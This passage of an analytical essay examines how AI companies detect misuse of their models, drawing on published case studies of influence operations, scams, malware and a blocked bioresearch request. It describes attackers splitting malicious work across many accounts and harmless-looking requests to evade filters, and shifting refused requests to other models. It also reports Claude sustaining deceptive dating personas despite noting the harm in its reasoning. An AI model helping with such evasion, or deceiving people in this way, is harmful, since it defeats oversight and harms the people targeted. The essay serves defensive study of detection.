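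| Malware aimed at people in Iran | Anthropic | Reported September 2026 | Not stated | Tools built and tested |
| AI personas on dating apps | Anthropic | April 2026 | Not stated | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |

Only the virus research was clearly discovered through a filter. Anthropic's phrase "internal detections" could refer to filters, patterns across accounts or something else. A search by investigators may also have started from a flag. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the company credits its investigators with finding the group and doesn't say whether the blocks alerted them.

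Anthropic is most open about how it first noticed influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It gives this information for all nine in its September report. Investigators' searches turned up five, internal detections two and outside tips two. Anthropic credits investigators with finding four of its six weapons cases but doesn't explain how the other two were found. It describes the attacks in its main hacking cases in great detail but doesn't say how it first noticed them.

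Anthropic argues that it can detect an influence operation while people are still building it, whereas a social network usually sees one only after the content has started to circulate. In all nine cases, though, at least some of the content reached websites, social media or broadcasters. Several of these operations had almost no audience, so Anthropic may still have acted before they did much harm. An operation that Anthropic stopped at the first draft would make an uninteresting case study, so the published cases may understate how often Anthropic stops operations that early.

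### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade the immune system. Such research can contribute to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military institute.

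Although the filter seemed to have blocked every exchange related to the request, Anthropic's staff investigated further because of the subject and the military connection. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

This is good evidence that a filter can provide the first lead, but not that the trigger rate can. A few blocked requests would barely change the invented service's daily total of 4,896 flags or biology's share of blocked requests. The block was useful because somebody read the request and noticed who was making it.

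It is unclear how early this warning came. A grant application suggests the research hadn't begun, but Anthropic later saw outputs from the same project and inferred that the work had gone beyond a proposal. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been operating before the block.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The platform's developers also arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse, so a fall in blocked requests would not mean the work had stopped, as with Zhipu's switch to other models.

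Anthropic's other biology cases show that what a filter blocks depends on its purpose. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu that had adapted to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. Two projects on toxins and venoms set off few blocks on any model. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might also become medicines.

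### A tip from WhatsApp

OpenAI began investigating a group of scammers in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, after a lead from WhatsApp. The group used ChatGPT to invent people and to write or translate their messages. Some members posed as romantic partners or investment experts, while others pretended to be police officers collecting fines. Based on the scammers' conversations, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

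WhatsApp was probably better placed to notice the scam. A request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone whose partner lives abroad, but a messaging service can see that one account is contacting many strangers, and those strangers can report it.

Some of the group's other requests were more distinctive. Its members created images of forged passports and legal notices, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. (OpenAI warns that some of the scammers may have been trafficked.) A filter for forged documents or a topic group about workers' debts could plausibly have revealed the scammers without WhatsApp's help.

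OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these requests set off a filter, or whether its staff found earlier flags when they looked back. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the group had used ChatGPT and why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp to notice it, but OpenAI doesn't address either question in its account of the case.

Other scams have come to OpenAI's attention in similar ways. OpenAI (2025) says it began investigating an earlier Cambodian scam because of a tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. In another case, OpenAI reports that scammers sending bulk text messages happened to send one to an OpenAI investigator, which a company can hardly plan for.

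AI companies also warn each other. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use several AI models. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to its platform. After this tip, Anthropic found an account producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. A detector for repeated prompt structures might also have found this account.

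Tips from messaging services or journalists tend to come late, usually after an operation has reached the public. Another AI company can send a tip earlier, because it may have seen the attackers while they were still preparing.

### Requests that looked harmless

Sometimes no single request reveals what an attacker is doing. One actor used 16 free Claude accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the actor also split projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development, and Anthropic admits its safeguards handled these less consistently.

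Dividing the work greatly reduces the number of flags. Suppose an attacker on the invented service makes ten openly malicious requests, of which the model refuses nine, followed by 200 harmless-looking ones. If the filter flags the harmless-looking requests at its usual false positive rate of 0.4%, it will flag 0.8 of them on average, so the nine refusals are almost the only warning. If the attacker spreads the malicious requests over 16 accounts, no account needs to have more than one refusal, so counting flags for each account won't help much either.

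An operator could still treat a clear refusal as a reason to read the same user's later requests together, even if each is acceptable alone. The operator would then also read the requests of many honest people whom the model had refused once.

OpenAI had a similar experience with the Russian-speaking criminals, who asked ChatGPT for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses after it refused their direct requests for malware. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single interactions. A small number of accounts kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. The company may have noticed this pattern first, or only after something else had led it to the accounts.

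A large operation can look harmless even if nobody has split it into smaller pieces. The company behind the dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that the customers thought they were talking to humans. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

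In a few of those exchanges, however, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but not in its reply. These could be examples of unfiltered inputs with unusual responses. An operator that searched the model's reasoning for such concerns and found many in one customer's traffic would have a reason to investigate. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the dating apps this way.

An attacker's range of techniques can also look unremarkable, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and had Claude automate 80–90% of the work. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave these attackers the highest possible risk score, 100. Yet they used 30 techniques, and several attackers rated low-risk used at least as many. They stood out because Claude carried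 out many stages of the attack in sequence and made decisions along the way. An alarm based on the number of techniques would therefore have either missed the campaign or gone off for many less serious attackers too.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic compared this campaign with 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

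In the most widely quoted result, 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. This figure includes accounts for which malware was only one of many activities, and the median account used 16 techniques. Claude was also used to disguise files or code by 64.7% of accounts, so the two groups must overlap heavily. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

These are percentages of banned accounts, and the percentages among all attackers may be very different. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and that left enough evidence for Guru and colleagues to classify the techniques used. They acknowledge that the 832 accounts are only a subset of those Anthropic banned that year. An attacker who made a few ordinary-looking requests could easily be excluded at any of these stages.

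Suppose, for simplicity, that the 832 were all the accounts Anthropic caught. The same 560 malware developers and 272 other attackers could then come from very different populations:

| | Anthropic catches 80% of both groups | Anthropic catches 80% of malware developers and 20% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Malware developers | 700 | 700 |
| Other attackers | 340 | 1,360 |
| Share who develop malware | 67% | 34% |
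| Attackers missed | 208 | 1,228 |

Even a larger list of banned accounts couldn't show which column is closer to the truth, because it would still include only accounts that Anthropic had caught.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are becoming more dangerous, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. The scores also draw on Anthropic's safety filters, so if those filters changed during the year, similar behaviour could have received different scores.

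### What outsiders would need to know

Neither company appears to have published how often its filters fired on any of these 12 operations before it noticed them, how long the first alert took, or how many honest users the same methods flagged. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a filter gave an early warning or added evidence to an investigation that had started elsewhere.

Anthropic sometimes reports how long an operation lasted, but that doesn't show when the first alert came. For example, one activist, who isn't in the table, attacked European political organisations for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

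Readers could tell whether the filter or the human review was slow if each case study gave four dates: the first known activity, the first flag, the first human review and the ban. Suppose two companies each have an operation that lasts 30 days. At one, the filter flags the operation on day 2, but nobody reads the flag until day 30. At the other, the filter first flags it on day 30. The first company needs more reviewers and the second needs a better filter, but their published case studies might look identical.

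The companies could also publish how many flags and refusals the attackers' accounts had received before the investigation began, along with the usual number for similar honest accounts. Nine refusals are weak evidence of misuse if many honest programmers get as many in a month.

These counts would be especially useful for operations discovered through outside tips, which are a partial test of the filters because the filters played no part in selecting them. If WhatsApp, journalists and other AI companies had exposed 20 operations, and the logs showed earlier flags on 15 of them, outsiders would have a rough idea of how often filters react to real attacks. They would still need to know whether those flags stood out from the false alarms.

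With two methods of detection, it is even possible to estimate how many attackers both have missed. Ecologists do something similar when they catch animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one method finds *A* accounts, the other finds *B*, and *C* accounts appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C*

Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, but they don't say how many each found. If the safeguards had found 600 and investigators had found 400, with 168 found by both, the estimated total would be about 1,429 accounts, and Anthropic would have missed about 600 of them.

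This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently, but investigators probably start from automated flags fairly often, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out attackers whom neither method could find. Outside tips would make a better second list if the people providing them hadn't relied on the company's flags.

False alarms are harder to learn about from case studies, because companies have little reason to describe investigations that found nothing. Anthropic did report that when it searched 30 days of activity associated with certain state institutions, most of the about 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, but it did not say how many investigations had ended without a ban. Both companies could publish how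 many alerts they investigated, how many they confirmed and how many bans they later reversed.

Companies might reasonably object that such figures would help attackers. Exact alarm thresholds and the number of requests a particular group made before anyone noticed should probably stay secret. But a company could publish its typical delay in noticing misuse and its total number of false alarms over a year, which would be much less useful to an attacker trying to avoid detection.
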